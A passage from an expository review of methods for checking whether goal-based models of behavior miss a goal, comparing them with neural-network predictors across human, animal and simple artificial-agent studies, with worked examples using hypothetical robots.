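With the same inputs and plenty of data, the networks did about as well as the simple model, but with only one game per participant they did worse. People choose less predictably when they have six choices left, perhaps because trying a machine at random is then more useful. If a hidden pattern had caused this extra variability, the networks should have narrowed the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of game, but it stayed at 6 to 8 percentage points. The networks may still have assigned somewhat better probabilities,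 because accuracy only measures how often people chose the option a model rated most likely.

A flexible predictor can gain an unfair advantage if information about the test choices leaks into its training. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, guarded against this by not using the test data to fit the networks or choose their settings. They also simulated agents whose learning rules they knew. Their networks predicted these agents as well as the true rules did, but no better. An observer can also use simulated agents to check for leakage, because a predictor without leakage cannot reliably beat the true policy on held-out data.

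If there is no leakage, a reliable gap reflects real regularities in the behavior. Whether those regularities are evidence of a goal depends on what gave the predictor its advantage.

### Extra inputs

A predictor may do better because it has more information. Past actions are especially informative because they reflect whatever drives the behavior. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated agents choosing among four options with drifting payouts. In one condition, the agents chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the option that had paid best in their experience. A language model trained on their choices and rewards had a loss of 0.392 nats. Another model, trained without the rewards, had a loss of 0.475, still far below the 1.386 of a uniform guess. An agent that keeps returning to an option has probably been earning well from it,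 so its past choices partly reveal its rewards.

Past actions can therefore help expose a missing goal even if the record leaves out what the goal is about. A predictor can still learn that the window robot's detours cluster on certain streets, even if the record does not show windows. But past actions also reflect habits and fatigue. A matched comparison gives both models the same history and lets the goal-based model use it, for example by modeling an agent that learns from past rewards.

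A predictor may also rely on different inputs than the agent does. When Xie replaced each simulated agent's past rewards with another agent's, the true policy's loss rose by 2.07 nats, but the language model's rose by only 0.19. If a predictor does almost as well without an input, that does not show that the agent ignored it.

The agent's identity is another input. When Luo and colleagues gave the networks each participant's identity, accuracy rose to 81.9% for games with one free choice and 75.9% for games with six. The corresponding change to the simple model is to fit separate parameters for each participant, but this lowered its accuracy in the shorter games from 80.7% to 79.9%, probably because each person supplied too little data for precise estimates. A network can avoid some of this error by using what it learns from one participant to predict another. The observer can get a similar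 benefit from a hierarchical model, which gives each person their own parameters but pulls uncertain estimates toward the group average.

### Habits, ties and mistakes

The idea of using a network to find what a learning model misses is several years old. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had 101 people press two buttons to earn snacks. About a third had depression and another third had bipolar disorder. One button paid out more often than the other, and the better button varied across 12 blocks. The standard model of such choices is Q-learning, which assumes that people want rewards and learn each button's value from experience. After each press, the value of the pressed button moves toward the outcome:

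new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1, and a soft-optimal rule turns the values into choices. Dezfouli and colleagues compared a network with three versions of Q-learning and a logistic regression on the last 18 presses. They tested each model on the choices of a person left out of its training. The regression was the best of the simpler models, but the network beat it by 0.07 nats per press in the healthy group, 0.11 in the group with depression and 0.13 in the group with bipolar disorder.

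To find out what the network had learned, they fed it invented sequences of presses and rewards, then looked for the same patterns in people's choices. Three stood out:

- **Switching after a reward.** Healthy people and those with depression were more likely to change buttons right after a snack. Standard Q-learning predicts the opposite, because a reward raises the value of the button just pressed.
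- **Switching after a long stay.** The longer healthy people had stayed with a button, the more likely they were to leave it.
- **Even alternation.** People with bipolar disorder, and to some extent those with depression, tended to press each button the same number of times before switching back. None of the simpler models reproduced the longer alternations, even when Q-learning tracked ten values for each button.

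These are patterns in how people press buttons to get snacks. Habits of choice explain them as well as a wish for variety does, and one can find some goal to fit almost any behavior.

A matched comparison gives the goal-based model similar habits and leaves its goal alone. One of the Q-learning versions already had a term for repeating the last action:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value + κ × repeat)

Here, "repeat" is 1 for the action the agent took last time and 0 for the others. A positive κ means the agent tends to repeat its last action, and a negative κ means it tends to switch. If adding this term closes the gap, the observer has no reason, based on the record, to add a goal. But the term can also account for behavior that a real goal produced. On a street with many windows, the window robot takes several detours in a row, and a habit of repeating would explain some of them.

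Ties give the predictor another advantage. If two routes are equally short, a model in which the robot cares only about length must give each a probability of 0.5. A robot that always goes left when routes tie produces a gap of up to 0.693 nats at each tie, even if it has no reason to prefer the left. The observer can add a fitted side preference to the goal-based model or score the tied decisions separately.

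The goal-based model may also assume the wrong kind of mistakes. Recall the agent that errs 5% of the time in each of two decisions, whether a mistake loses 1 point or 10. The best soft-optimal policy leaves a gap of 0.177 nats per decision. The observer can allow for careless mistakes by mixing in a random choice:

P(action) = (1 − ε) × soft-optimal probability + ε / number of actions

With ε = 0.1 and a very large β, this model predicts a 5% chance of error in each of the two decisions. The gap disappears without any change to the goal.

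### Adaptation to an individual

Suppose half the robots in a building take the shorter route 90% of the time and the other half take it 58% of the time. All of them care only about length and differ only in β. A goal-based model with one β for every robot predicts 74% and has an average loss of 0.573 nats. With a separate β for each robot, the average loss falls to 0.503 nats. The gap of 0.070 nats appears even though the first model isn't missing a goal.

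A predictor can gain most of this advantage without being told which robot it is predicting. If a robot takes the shorter route at nine of its first ten forks, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 12 to 1 that it is one of the more reliable robots, and the best estimate of the probability that it takes the shorter route at the next fork is 0.88. If it does so at six of the ten, the best estimate is 0.59. A recurrent network can learn to approximate this calculation. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its memory changes with each choice the robot makes, so it makes different predictions for different robots. This is called in-context adaptation.

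Katahira (2025), in *Excessive Flexibility?*, measured the effect in simulations. A hundred agents chose between two options whose reward probabilities switched every 50 choices. The agents used a form of Q-learning in which the value of the unchosen option fades. Half had a learning rate of 0.1 and half 0.9. Each completed two sessions of 200 choices, one for fitting and one for testing.

Katahira trained one network on all the agents and compared it with the true learning model, fitted with one set of parameters for everyone. The fitted learning rate was intermediate, too high for half the agents and too low for the others. For typical agents, the fitted model's divergence from the true policy was about 0.05 nats per choice. The network predicted poorly for about the first 20 choices and then followed each agent closely, with an overall divergence below 0.01 nats per choice. The expected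 gap was therefore at least about 0.04 nats per choice, even though the learning model had the right rule and goal. When Katahira fitted that model to each agent separately, it predicted at least as well as the network.

Fitting each agent separately can also hide a flaw. In another simulation, agents learned at different rates from good and bad surprises, and their parameters varied continuously. The network adapted only partly to each agent. Ordinary Q-learning, which has only one learning rate, scored about the same as the network when fitted to each agent. An observer would have seen no gap and might have concluded that the Q-learning model was missing nothing.

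A gap is more informative when the goal-based model has parameters fitted to each individual. If the network still predicts better, the model probably lacks something, but equal accuracy is only weak evidence that the model is complete. If the network outperforms only a model with shared parameters, the gap may arise just because the network adapts to each individual.

Katahira found no dependable way to stop a network from adapting. Stopping training early worked in the first simulation, where the network learned the agents' common rule before it learned to tell them apart. But in a simulation without individual differences, a network stopped too early had not learned the common rule. Making the network smaller did not help, because two or three units were enough for it to adapt.

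The observer can at least check whether a network has adapted:

1. Give it 50 choices and rewards from a simulated agent.
2. Let it continue the sequence by making its own choices.
3. Fit a learning model to those choices.
4. Repeat this with agents that have many different learning rates.

If the fitted learning rates all cluster around one value, the network probably makes little use of individual differences. In the first simulation, the fully trained network produced learning rates near 0.1 and 0.9, while the network stopped early produced rates near 0.5.

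Katahira applied this check to networks trained on human choices. In a study of 143 people with 24 choices for each pair of options, the check showed little adaptation, yet the network did better than every learning model with shared parameters, so those models may lack something. In a study of 40 people with 160 choices per session, the network again did better, but the check showed signs of weak adaptation, which made its advantage harder to interpret.

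The same doubt applies to the experiment with the snacks. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted each model with one set of parameters per group, and people averaged over 100 presses per block, which gave the predictor plenty of time to adapt. They raised this possibility themselves. The habits they found are visible in people's choices, so adaptation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but may have widened it.

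Another remedy is to let the goal-based model adapt as well. The observer starts with a range of plausible values of β for a new robot and updates their probabilities after each choice. In the building with two kinds of robot, this gives the 0.88 and 0.59 calculated above. The goal-based model then matches the ideal predictor, even for robots that neither has seen. If an agent's carelessness or learning rate changes during a session, the model must allow for that too, because Katahira found that networks can track such changes.

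### Noise or model error in one individual

A model may predict a particular person badly because the model is wrong or because the person's behavior is noisy. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) used networks to distinguish these causes in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*. Their "predictive gap" is a model's entire shortfall from perfect prediction, including the part due to noise. They attribute the model's poor predictions to model error if a network predicts the person much better, and to noise if the network does no better.

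Ger and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated agents in a two-stage task. The first choice usually leads to one of two situations, and a second choice there may earn a reward. A hundred agents combined planning with learning from rewards, a hundred repeated their earlier choices regardless of the results, and a hundred chose at random with a bias toward one hand that could differ between odd and even trials. Ger and colleagues then imagined three laboratories, each with researchers who knew only one of these rules. The researchers would fit their rule and a network to each agent, and flag the agent if the network predicted held-out choices better than the rule did.

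This classified 86% of the agents correctly. With logistic regression in place of the network, accuracy was 70%, little better than the two thirds achieved by always answering that an agent did not follow the laboratory's rule. The test was also somewhat easy for the network, because Ger and colleagues first trained it on 200 other agents that covered all three rules, including those each laboratory did not know about.

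The results show that a network can detect a wrong model, but not specifically a missing goal. A laboratory that knew only the planning rule would be right to flag agents whose rule was to repeat themselves or favor one hand, but neither rule involves a goal.

Ger and colleagues also estimated noise from how long a network could train before its predictions on validation data began to get worse. Noisier behavior contains less to learn, so this happens sooner. The correlation between an agent's true noise and the length of useful training was between −0.62 and −0.74 for the three rules. The length also depends on the amount of data and the network's settings, so it can only be used to compare individuals when both are the same.

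Ger and colleagues applied both methods to 54 people aged 14 to 24. The planning model predicted people with lower IQ scores slightly less well, with a correlation of 0.28. The network improved on the model by a similar amount at all levels of IQ. Training also stopped improving the network's predictions sooner for people with lower scores, after 227 passes through the data on average, compared with 333 for those with higher scores. Ger and colleagues tentatively concluded that people with lower scores chose more noisily and that the planning model was no more wrong about them than about others. But the three sessions took place over about 18 months, and a change of strategy between sessions could have looked like noise.

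The network's improvement for the group as a whole is harder to interpret, because some of it may have come from extra data. Ger and colleagues had first trained the network on data from 515 other people, while they fitted the planning model to one session from one person at a time.

### How large should the predictor be?

Ji-An and colleagues matched models by how many quantities they carry from one choice to the next, rather than by parameter count, which is a poor measure of what a network can do. Q-learning with two options carries two values, and each unit of their networks carries one. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for most learning models, but the networks have no more memory.

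In the animal experiments, Ji-An and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same inputs and fitted them to each animal separately, which removes two of the advantages described above. Monkeys, rats and mice chose between two options whose chances of reward changed over time. In the more complicated tasks, the options led to rewards through an intermediate step. There were more than 30 learning models, and at every memory size, the network predicted choices better than all the learning models of that size. Networks with two units predicted the monkeys' choices best and were enough for the rats, while predicting the mice in the hardest task took four units. Larger networks were no better, and some were worse because there was too little data to train them. In three human tasks, which mostly had more options, the best networks had 5 to 20 units, and networks with 50 units did about as well.

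The observer can therefore start with one unit and add more until the score on validation data stops improving. If a much larger network does no better, the smaller one probably has enough units. A gap that appears with only two units is also hard to attribute to the network's size, although Katahira's results show that even two units can adapt to individuals.

The networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices per animal before they beat the learning models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by training a large network on many animals and then training a small one to reproduce the large network's probabilities for one animal. For one mouse, this cut the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350. But the small network benefits from data on other animals, so a fair comparison has to let the goal-based model learn from them too.

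Small networks also make it easier to find the source of a gap. In Q-learning, the value of an option falls toward zero when choosing it earns nothing. In a two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices, the unrewarded option's value moved toward the value of the other option instead. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to Q-learning, and the new model predicted almost as well as the network. Most of the gap had come from how the monkey learned, and the model's goal of earning rewards did not have to change.

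## How can a missing goal be told from other causes?

The monkeys' prediction gap came mostly from how they learned, but with an unfamiliar agent the cause could equally be a missing goal, a habit or a wrong rule for turning goals into actions. The observer can narrow down the cause by finding the decisions that produce the gap, replacing one part of the goal-based model with something more flexible, adding a suspected goal and refitting the model, or changing the agent's situation.

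### Finding the decisions behind the gap

A missing goal usually affects some decisions much more than others. Forks with a window produce most of the window robot's gap, for example, so an observer who studies them may notice the windows. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this kind of inspection into a procedure:

1. Train a neural network to predict the behavior.
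2. Fit a simple model that people can interpret.
3. Find the situations where the two models' predictions differ most, and look for what they have in common.
4. Add that to the simple model, and repeat until both models predict equally well.

Agrawal and colleagues tried it on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. People in more than 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions. The researchers used the 15.2 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

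Their simple model is goal-based. It gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and adds up the values on each side. It subtracts a penalty if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally, and another if the car must swerve to save them. A soft-optimal rule then turns the two totals into a probability. The network predicted worse than this model when trained on little data, but better when trained on a lot.

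The third step compares the simple model with the network, not with what people actually did. Let f be the true probability of a choice, g the simple model's prediction, and y the recorded value, which is f plus noise with variance σ². Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

With a great many dilemmas, some records will be far from f by chance, and these rise to the top of any list of the model's worst errors. If the observer uses the network's prediction f̂ in place of y, the last term becomes

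average of [2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

This shrinks as the network gets closer to f. Once it is smaller than σ², the network is a better guide than the data.

The simple model differed most from the data on a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 people, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, whereas the simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people made that choice, so the simple model was probably right and the 99.4% figure misleading.

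The two models differed most on another kind of dilemma, in which the car would kill a person crossing illegally unless it swerved and killed an animal crossing legally. In one such case, 30% of people let the car kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the simple model predicted 70%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle of saving humans over animals regardless of circumstances. Among the smaller differences, they found a preference for the young over the old. Both preferences were among six contrasts that the experiment's designers had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four too. Later rounds added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with crossing signals and the car's direction.

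| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas | Approximate loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Original simple model | 75.6% | 0.526 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.511 |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% | 0.510 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.502 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.500 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.500 |

The losses are half the reported scores on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a small penalty for each parameter. The penalty hardly matters with this much data. The six contrasts closed more than half of the 0.026-nat gap, and the last round closed practically all of it.

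The principle of saving humans over animals is about as close as this kind of research has come to finding a missing goal, but another explanation fits the same dilemmas. People may care about swerving and illegal crossing just as the original model assumed, but not add the two penalties together. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the form of their simple model may be wrong, and inspection can't settle this, because it shows where a model fails but not why. Their later additions also look less like goals. With the new principle, the model began to err on choices between criminals and animals, so they made an exception for criminals. They could also use the designers' list of contrasts, and an observer of an unfamiliar agent would have no such list.

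### Automating the search

Inspection requires a large dataset and a lot of time examining dilemmas. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, tried to remove both requirements. They replaced the network trained for the task with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. They used a second language model, Qwen3-32B, for the inspection.

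Participants judged which of two invented products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was, from 90% down to 60%. Binz and colleagues started from three simple strategies, such as following the most reliable expert who preferred one product, or counting approvals. They flagged every decision to which Centaur gave a log probability at least 0.05 higher than the strategy did. Qwen3-32B received these decisions with the strategy's code and rewrote the code to predict them better. This happened five times in each of 30 runs.

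The rewritten models had an average AIC (lower is better) of 80.7 per participant, and the best scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Random guessing over the 96 decisions would score about 133. One of the best models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which placed it between two of the starting strategies. This improved the account of how people weigh evidence, while their aim of picking the better product stayed the same.

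The comparison with Centaur is biased in favor of the new models. The same participants' decisions were used to find the flaws, fit the parameters and calculate the scores. AIC corrects for the number of fitted parameters, but not for trying many versions of the code and reporting the best. Qwen3-32B was also given only decisions that Centaur had predicted better.

Centaur's use as a reference has also been questioned. Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, reported in 2025 that it keeps most of its accuracy without the task instructions or when given only a participant's earlier choices. If so, a gap measured against Centaur, and the decisions it flags, may mostly reflect habits and individual differences rather than a missing goal. Oh and Gobet note that each pair of critics tested only four experiments. They tested 27, keeping the wording of the prompts but replacing the details of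 the stimuli and feedback with generic placeholders. Their models lost 76% of the information they had learned and predicted worse than chance, so earlier choices alone could not explain their accuracy. These models were smaller than Centaur but trained on the same data.

### Replacing one component at a time

A gap could come from any part of a goal-based model. If the observer replaces only one part with a neural network and the gap closes, the fault was probably in that part.

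Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, did this with 617,871 choices by 862 people. On each trial, a participant chose one of four options and received between 1 and 100 points. The payouts drifted over time. They started with the best of 48 versions of Q-learning, one in which the values of unchosen options fade and the last choice gets a bonus or penalty. They then relaxed the constraints on one part after another, and tested every model on people outside its training data.

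| Model | What it could learn freely | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model | Six parameters | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The formulas for updating values and repeating choices | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The same, using information about all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | The same, using a separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | Everything | 68.3% |

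Allowing new formulas barely narrowed the gap. RL-ANN could have learned that large rewards count for less than their size suggests, or that disappointments count double, but it learned a nearly linear formula, like that of ordinary Q-learning. Adding information about the other options closed about 60% of the gap, and adding memory closed the rest.

In Q-learning, the values are the only record of past rewards. Memory-ANN stores the past in a separate memory, which changes how it responds to the next reward. Part of this memory tracked the last few rewards, and part tracked how high rewards had been over the whole session. The memory's main component controlled how sharply the model distinguished large rewards from small ones. It also predicted how quickly people responded, although response times were not in the training data.

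The model reproduced human habits that the other models missed. People tended to stay with an option whose payout had just risen, while Q-learning prefers an option whose earlier payout was higher, because the higher earlier payout raises its running average. People also chose the same option about 7 times in a row on average, compared with only 4.5 times for RL-ANN. Between these streaks, people sometimes tried all four options in turn.

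Points are the goal in every model in the table, so the gap closed without a new goal. This is weaker evidence against a missing goal than it appears, because a flexible component can reproduce the effects of a goal that the model leaves out. The participants received no bonus for their points, and some of them may have wanted variety or an easy rhythm of key presses. Memory-ANN's record of past choices could represent either preference as a pattern of repetition. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to all participants, and they acknowledge that some of the memory's advantage may come from adapting to individuals, though their further analyses ruled this out as the whole explanation.

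In the window robot example, a wrong replacement for the missing goal can remove most of the gap. Suppose the observer keeps length as the only goal but lets β differ between forks with a window and forks without one. At window forks, the best nonnegative β is zero, which gives each route a probability of 0.5. The gap then falls by 70%, from 0.248 to 0.074 nats, and the observer might conclude that windows distract the robot.

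Replacing a component is more informative when each component has a narrow role. Liang describes a study of lotteries in which Peterson and colleagues (2021) let networks learn two functions, one for how much people value each amount of money and one for how they distort probabilities. The first is part of what people want, and the second is part of how they perceive the lottery. The model predicted slightly better with both functions than with only the first, so even the best possible curve for the value of money could not make up for leaving out distorted probabilities.

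### Adding the goal and refitting

Once the observer suspects a particular goal, the direct test is to add it to the candidate set, refit, and calculate

share of the gap closed = (old gap − new gap) / old gap

For the window robot, adding windows to the goal closes 100% of the gap. If adding a goal closes only a tenth of the gap, either that goal is wrong or its absence is one of several causes.

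The result means little if the observer scores the new goal on the same decisions that suggested it. Suppose the observer has 100 forks from the careless robot, which has no missing goal, and considers 20 irrelevant features, such as tile color or the number of doors. Fitting a weight to one feature improves the fit by about half a nat on average, but the best of the 20 typically improves it by about 2.2 nats. If the best feature is the number of doors, the robot seems to care about doors. On 100 new forks, adding that goal with the same weight would make the predictions worse by about 2.2 nats. A person looking through a list of errors considers far more than 20 features, usually without counting them.

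Agrawal and colleagues accordingly treated their additions as hypotheses, and tested three of them in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants. In all 18 comparisons in the first experiment, people choosing between saving a human and a dog saved the human 11 to 28% less often when the human was a criminal. The other two experiments tested more complicated patterns, such as people excusing a child for crossing illegally but being less forgiving if an adult is with the child. They found 7 of the 8 effects they had predicted in these two experiments, and no significant effect in 11 of the 12 comparisons where they had predicted none.

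Fresh data removes the effect of chance, but an observer can still design a goal that copies the behavior. An observer who has listed the forks where the window robot takes the longer route could propose that the robot likes the carpets at exactly those forks. This goal would close the gap completely, including on every new trip through the building. This would only confirm that the robot behaves differently at those forks, which the gap had already shown.

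Closing the gap is better evidence of a missing goal when the added goal also predicts decisions that played no part in its design. In an example Liang gives, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) found that a machine-learning algorithm predicted people's first moves in games better than the level-1 model, which treats every player as responding to a random opponent. In all the games that the algorithm predicted correctly and the model did not, people seemed to avoid risky actions. Fudenberg and Liang then changed what the model's players want, so that they valued extra money less the more they already had. The revised model predicted as well as the algorithm, and it continued to do well on new games, including some that other researchers analyzed later.

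### Moving the windows

A habit can also predict behavior perfectly as long as nothing changes. A second robot, the habit robot, could be indifferent to windows but still take the longer route 90% of the time at the same 20% of forks as the window robot, perhaps because of how someone once trained it. The two robots behave identically, so both have a gap of 0.248 nats, and no analysis of the existing record can distinguish them.

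Now suppose builders move every window to a fork that had none. The window robot now takes the longer route at the new places and no longer at the old ones, while the habit robot keeps taking the same routes as before. The table shows the losses of three models that the observer fitted before the move and hasn't updated.

| Model | Before the move, either robot | After the move, window robot | After the move, habit robot |
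|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| Length and windows | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.028 |
| Length and location of the fork | 0.325 | 1.028 | 0.325 |

The move changes the situation at 40% of the forks, and each of those forks adds an average of 1.76 nats of evidence for the correct explanation. Two or three are usually enough to pass the 3.0-nat threshold.

An unconstrained predictor could have learned either of the last two models, because windows and locations went together in its training data. If it learned locations, its 0.248-nat advantage over the length model for the window robot becomes a 0.455-nat deficit, even though the length model still lacks a goal. The observer therefore has to compare explicit explanations after the change instead of relying on the old predictor.

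Moving the windows does not expose every habit. Someone might have trained a robot to take the longer route whenever it sees a window, and it would keep doing this wherever the windows were moved. The observer can test for this habit by putting a window on the shorter route. A robot with the goals of seeing windows and keeping its route short will then almost always take the shorter route, while the robot with the habit will keep taking the longer one. If the habit is to turn toward windows, the observer can arrange a fork where the only way past the window begins with a turn away from it. The more such arrangements a robot handles correctly, the less of its behavior a habit can explain. The robot also needs current information about where the windows are. If it plans its route from an old map, it will visit the forks that used to have windows for a while, even though its goal is to see windows.

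Flexible models have trouble in practice when situations change. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) compared economic models with machine learning on people's valuations of two-prize lotteries, using data from 44 groups of participants in 14 earlier papers. When they trained and tested the models on the same group, each of two flexible methods had a smaller error than prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

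They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. They divided each model's error there by the smallest error that any of the models could reach when fitted directly to the second group, so a score near 1 is as good as possible. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest, which is more flexible, sometimes did as well as prospect theory but did much worse when it failed.

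The flexible models' disadvantage appeared when the lotteries changed, which suggests that the random forest's errors did not come from learning quirks of a particular group. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, almost everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries, and among those groups all the methods had nearly the same errors. Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1. But if a new lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, expected utility predicts about $10.80 and the tree still predicts $3.

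When an unconstrained predictor fails in a new situation, the observer can't infer that the original gap came from a habit, because the predictor may have had no basis for extrapolating, as with the decision tree. A goal-based model can also succeed in new situations even though its list of goals is incomplete. The length model did no worse after the windows moved, because it had never included them.

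Choosing what to change matters as much as making a change. Testing new people on the same lotteries revealed almost no difference between the models, and testing a new robot of the same kind in an unaltered building would reveal none either. Liang describes a systematic way to find revealing situations. Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict where the level-1 model would fail, used it to select difficult cases from a large set of newly generated games, and had people play them. The level-1 model predicted poorly in these games, and people's choices followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better. An observer with two explanations of a gap can likewise look for situations where the explanations' predictions differ most.

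### A wrong rule for acting on goals

All of this assumes that the goal-based model has roughly the right rule for turning goals into actions. If it doesn't, a gap may appear even when no goal is missing, or a flexible reward may hide the mistake and lead the observer to infer a goal that the agent doesn't have.

Some mistakes about the agent's decision rule do little harm to the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who assumes the soft-optimal rule, places no limits on the reward, and sees the agent's exact policy. If the agent follows another rule but takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes, the inferred reward still identifies the best policies correctly. If only β is wrong, the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly. No other mistake about the rule is guaranteed to preserve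 this ranking. An observer who assumes that the agent never errs has no such guarantee for any mistake about the rule.

Errors about the agent's patience or its surroundings are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. At 0.5, the two rewards have little relation to each other. The inferred reward can be 0.5 or more from the true one if the observer is even slightly wrong about where actions lead or about the agent's discount rate (the factor by which the agent reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay).

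Even a tiny difference in behavior can matter this much. A robot that takes the shorter route 50.1% of the time is almost impossible to tell apart from one that takes it 49.9% of the time, yet the first slightly prefers short routes and the second slightly prefers long ones. These are worst-case results whose proofs depend on particular pairs of rewards. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidate rewards might exclude such pairs, as long as it still contains the true reward.

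The example of an impatient robot shows which of the four tests can mislead an observer who assumes the wrong rule. The robot chooses between charger A, which gives 10 units of energy immediately, and charger B, which gives 11 units after two steps. It multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, so B is worth 11 × 0.81 = 8.9 to it. With β = 2, it chooses A 90% of the time. The observer knows β but assumes a factor of 0.99, which makes B worth 10.8, and therefore expects the robot to prefer B.

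Inspection shows that the gap comes from choices between the two chargers, which suggests that the robot likes something about A. Adding a liking for A worth 1.9 units to the model closes the gap completely, on new trips as well as old ones. Both tests therefore support a goal that the robot doesn't have. Replacing one component doesn't identify the cause either, because freeing the discount rate closes the gap as well as freeing the reward does. The observer may reasonably prefer the discount rate explanation because it adds no new goal, but the record fits both explanations equally well.

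Changing the delays can distinguish the two explanations. If both chargers deliver immediately, the robot compares 10 units with 11 and chooses A only 12% of the time, whereas a robot that really had the liking for A that the observer invented would choose it 85% of the time. A change that leaves the delays as they were would not distinguish them. New starting points would not help either if the reward can assign any value to any move, because the observer can then match the robot's policy everywhere in the building.

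A failed prediction after a change is also ambiguous, because several rewards can fit the same behavior in one environment and make different predictions in another. Skalse and Abate show in their 2023 paper that none of the standard rules guarantees finding the best policies once actions lead to different places, even when the rule is correct. The observer may therefore have the right rule but have picked the wrong reward from several that fit the behavior equally well. The observer can learn more from several changes than from one. Across a range of delays, a single discount factor of 0.9 will explain all of the impatient robot's choices, while the supposed liking for charger A would need a different strength for each delay.

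## What has the comparison shown in artificial agents?

The comparison is easier with artificial agents than with people or mice, because an observer can run an agent in any situation and can sometimes read the probability of each action before the agent acts. Yet few researchers have made the comparison. Orseau and colleagues tried an early version in *Agents and Devices*, asking whether goals or reflexes better explain the movements of an object in a grid.

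### Goals against reflexes

The object is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right among walls and four balloons of different colors. The experimenters steered it along various paths, and two models predicted each move from the ones before it.

The goal-based model, which Orseau and colleagues call the agent, assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the four balloons, each equally likely at the start. It computes the shortest routes to each balloon and assumes that the triangle makes a move along a shortest route to its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The model averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and updates its estimate of the triangle's reliability after each move. After eight shortest-route moves in a row toward a balloon, it assigns probability 9/10 to another such move if that balloon is the goal.

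The unconstrained predictor is the device, which uses only the triangle's last move and the cell in front of the triangle. Each combination of the two is a context. If a context has occurred n times and a certain move has followed it k times, the device gives that move a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) the next time the context occurs. Each possible move therefore gets 1/4 in a new context, and a move that has followed three times out of three gets 4/7.

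Both models use only earlier moves to make each prediction, so the comparison needs no separate test data. However, each total includes what the model loses while it is still learning. With equal prior probabilities for the two models, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = 1 / (1 + exp(agent's loss − device's loss))

| Path | Device's loss in nats | Agent's loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
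| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Roundabout route to a balloon, 66 steps | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Change of target on the way | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if goals may switch |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path, the agent model wins by 6.9 nats, which makes the odds in its favor about 940 to 1.

When the target changes, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the goal has to stay the same, the agent model must treat many of these moves as errors, and the device model predicts better by 27.7 nats. That result alone would suggest that the triangle was just reacting to its surroundings. Orseau and colleagues then let the goal change, because psychologists had noted that people often switch targets midway. They set the chance of a switch at step t to 1/(t + 1), so a switch at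 step 20 adds about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats to the agent model's loss. Even with this addition, its total loss falls by 61.8 nats, and it beats the device model by 34.2. The agent model had included all four goals from the start and lacked only the hypothesis that the triangle could switch between them. Models of thirsty mice improved in a similar way, but the experimenters had chosen the triangle's path themselves.

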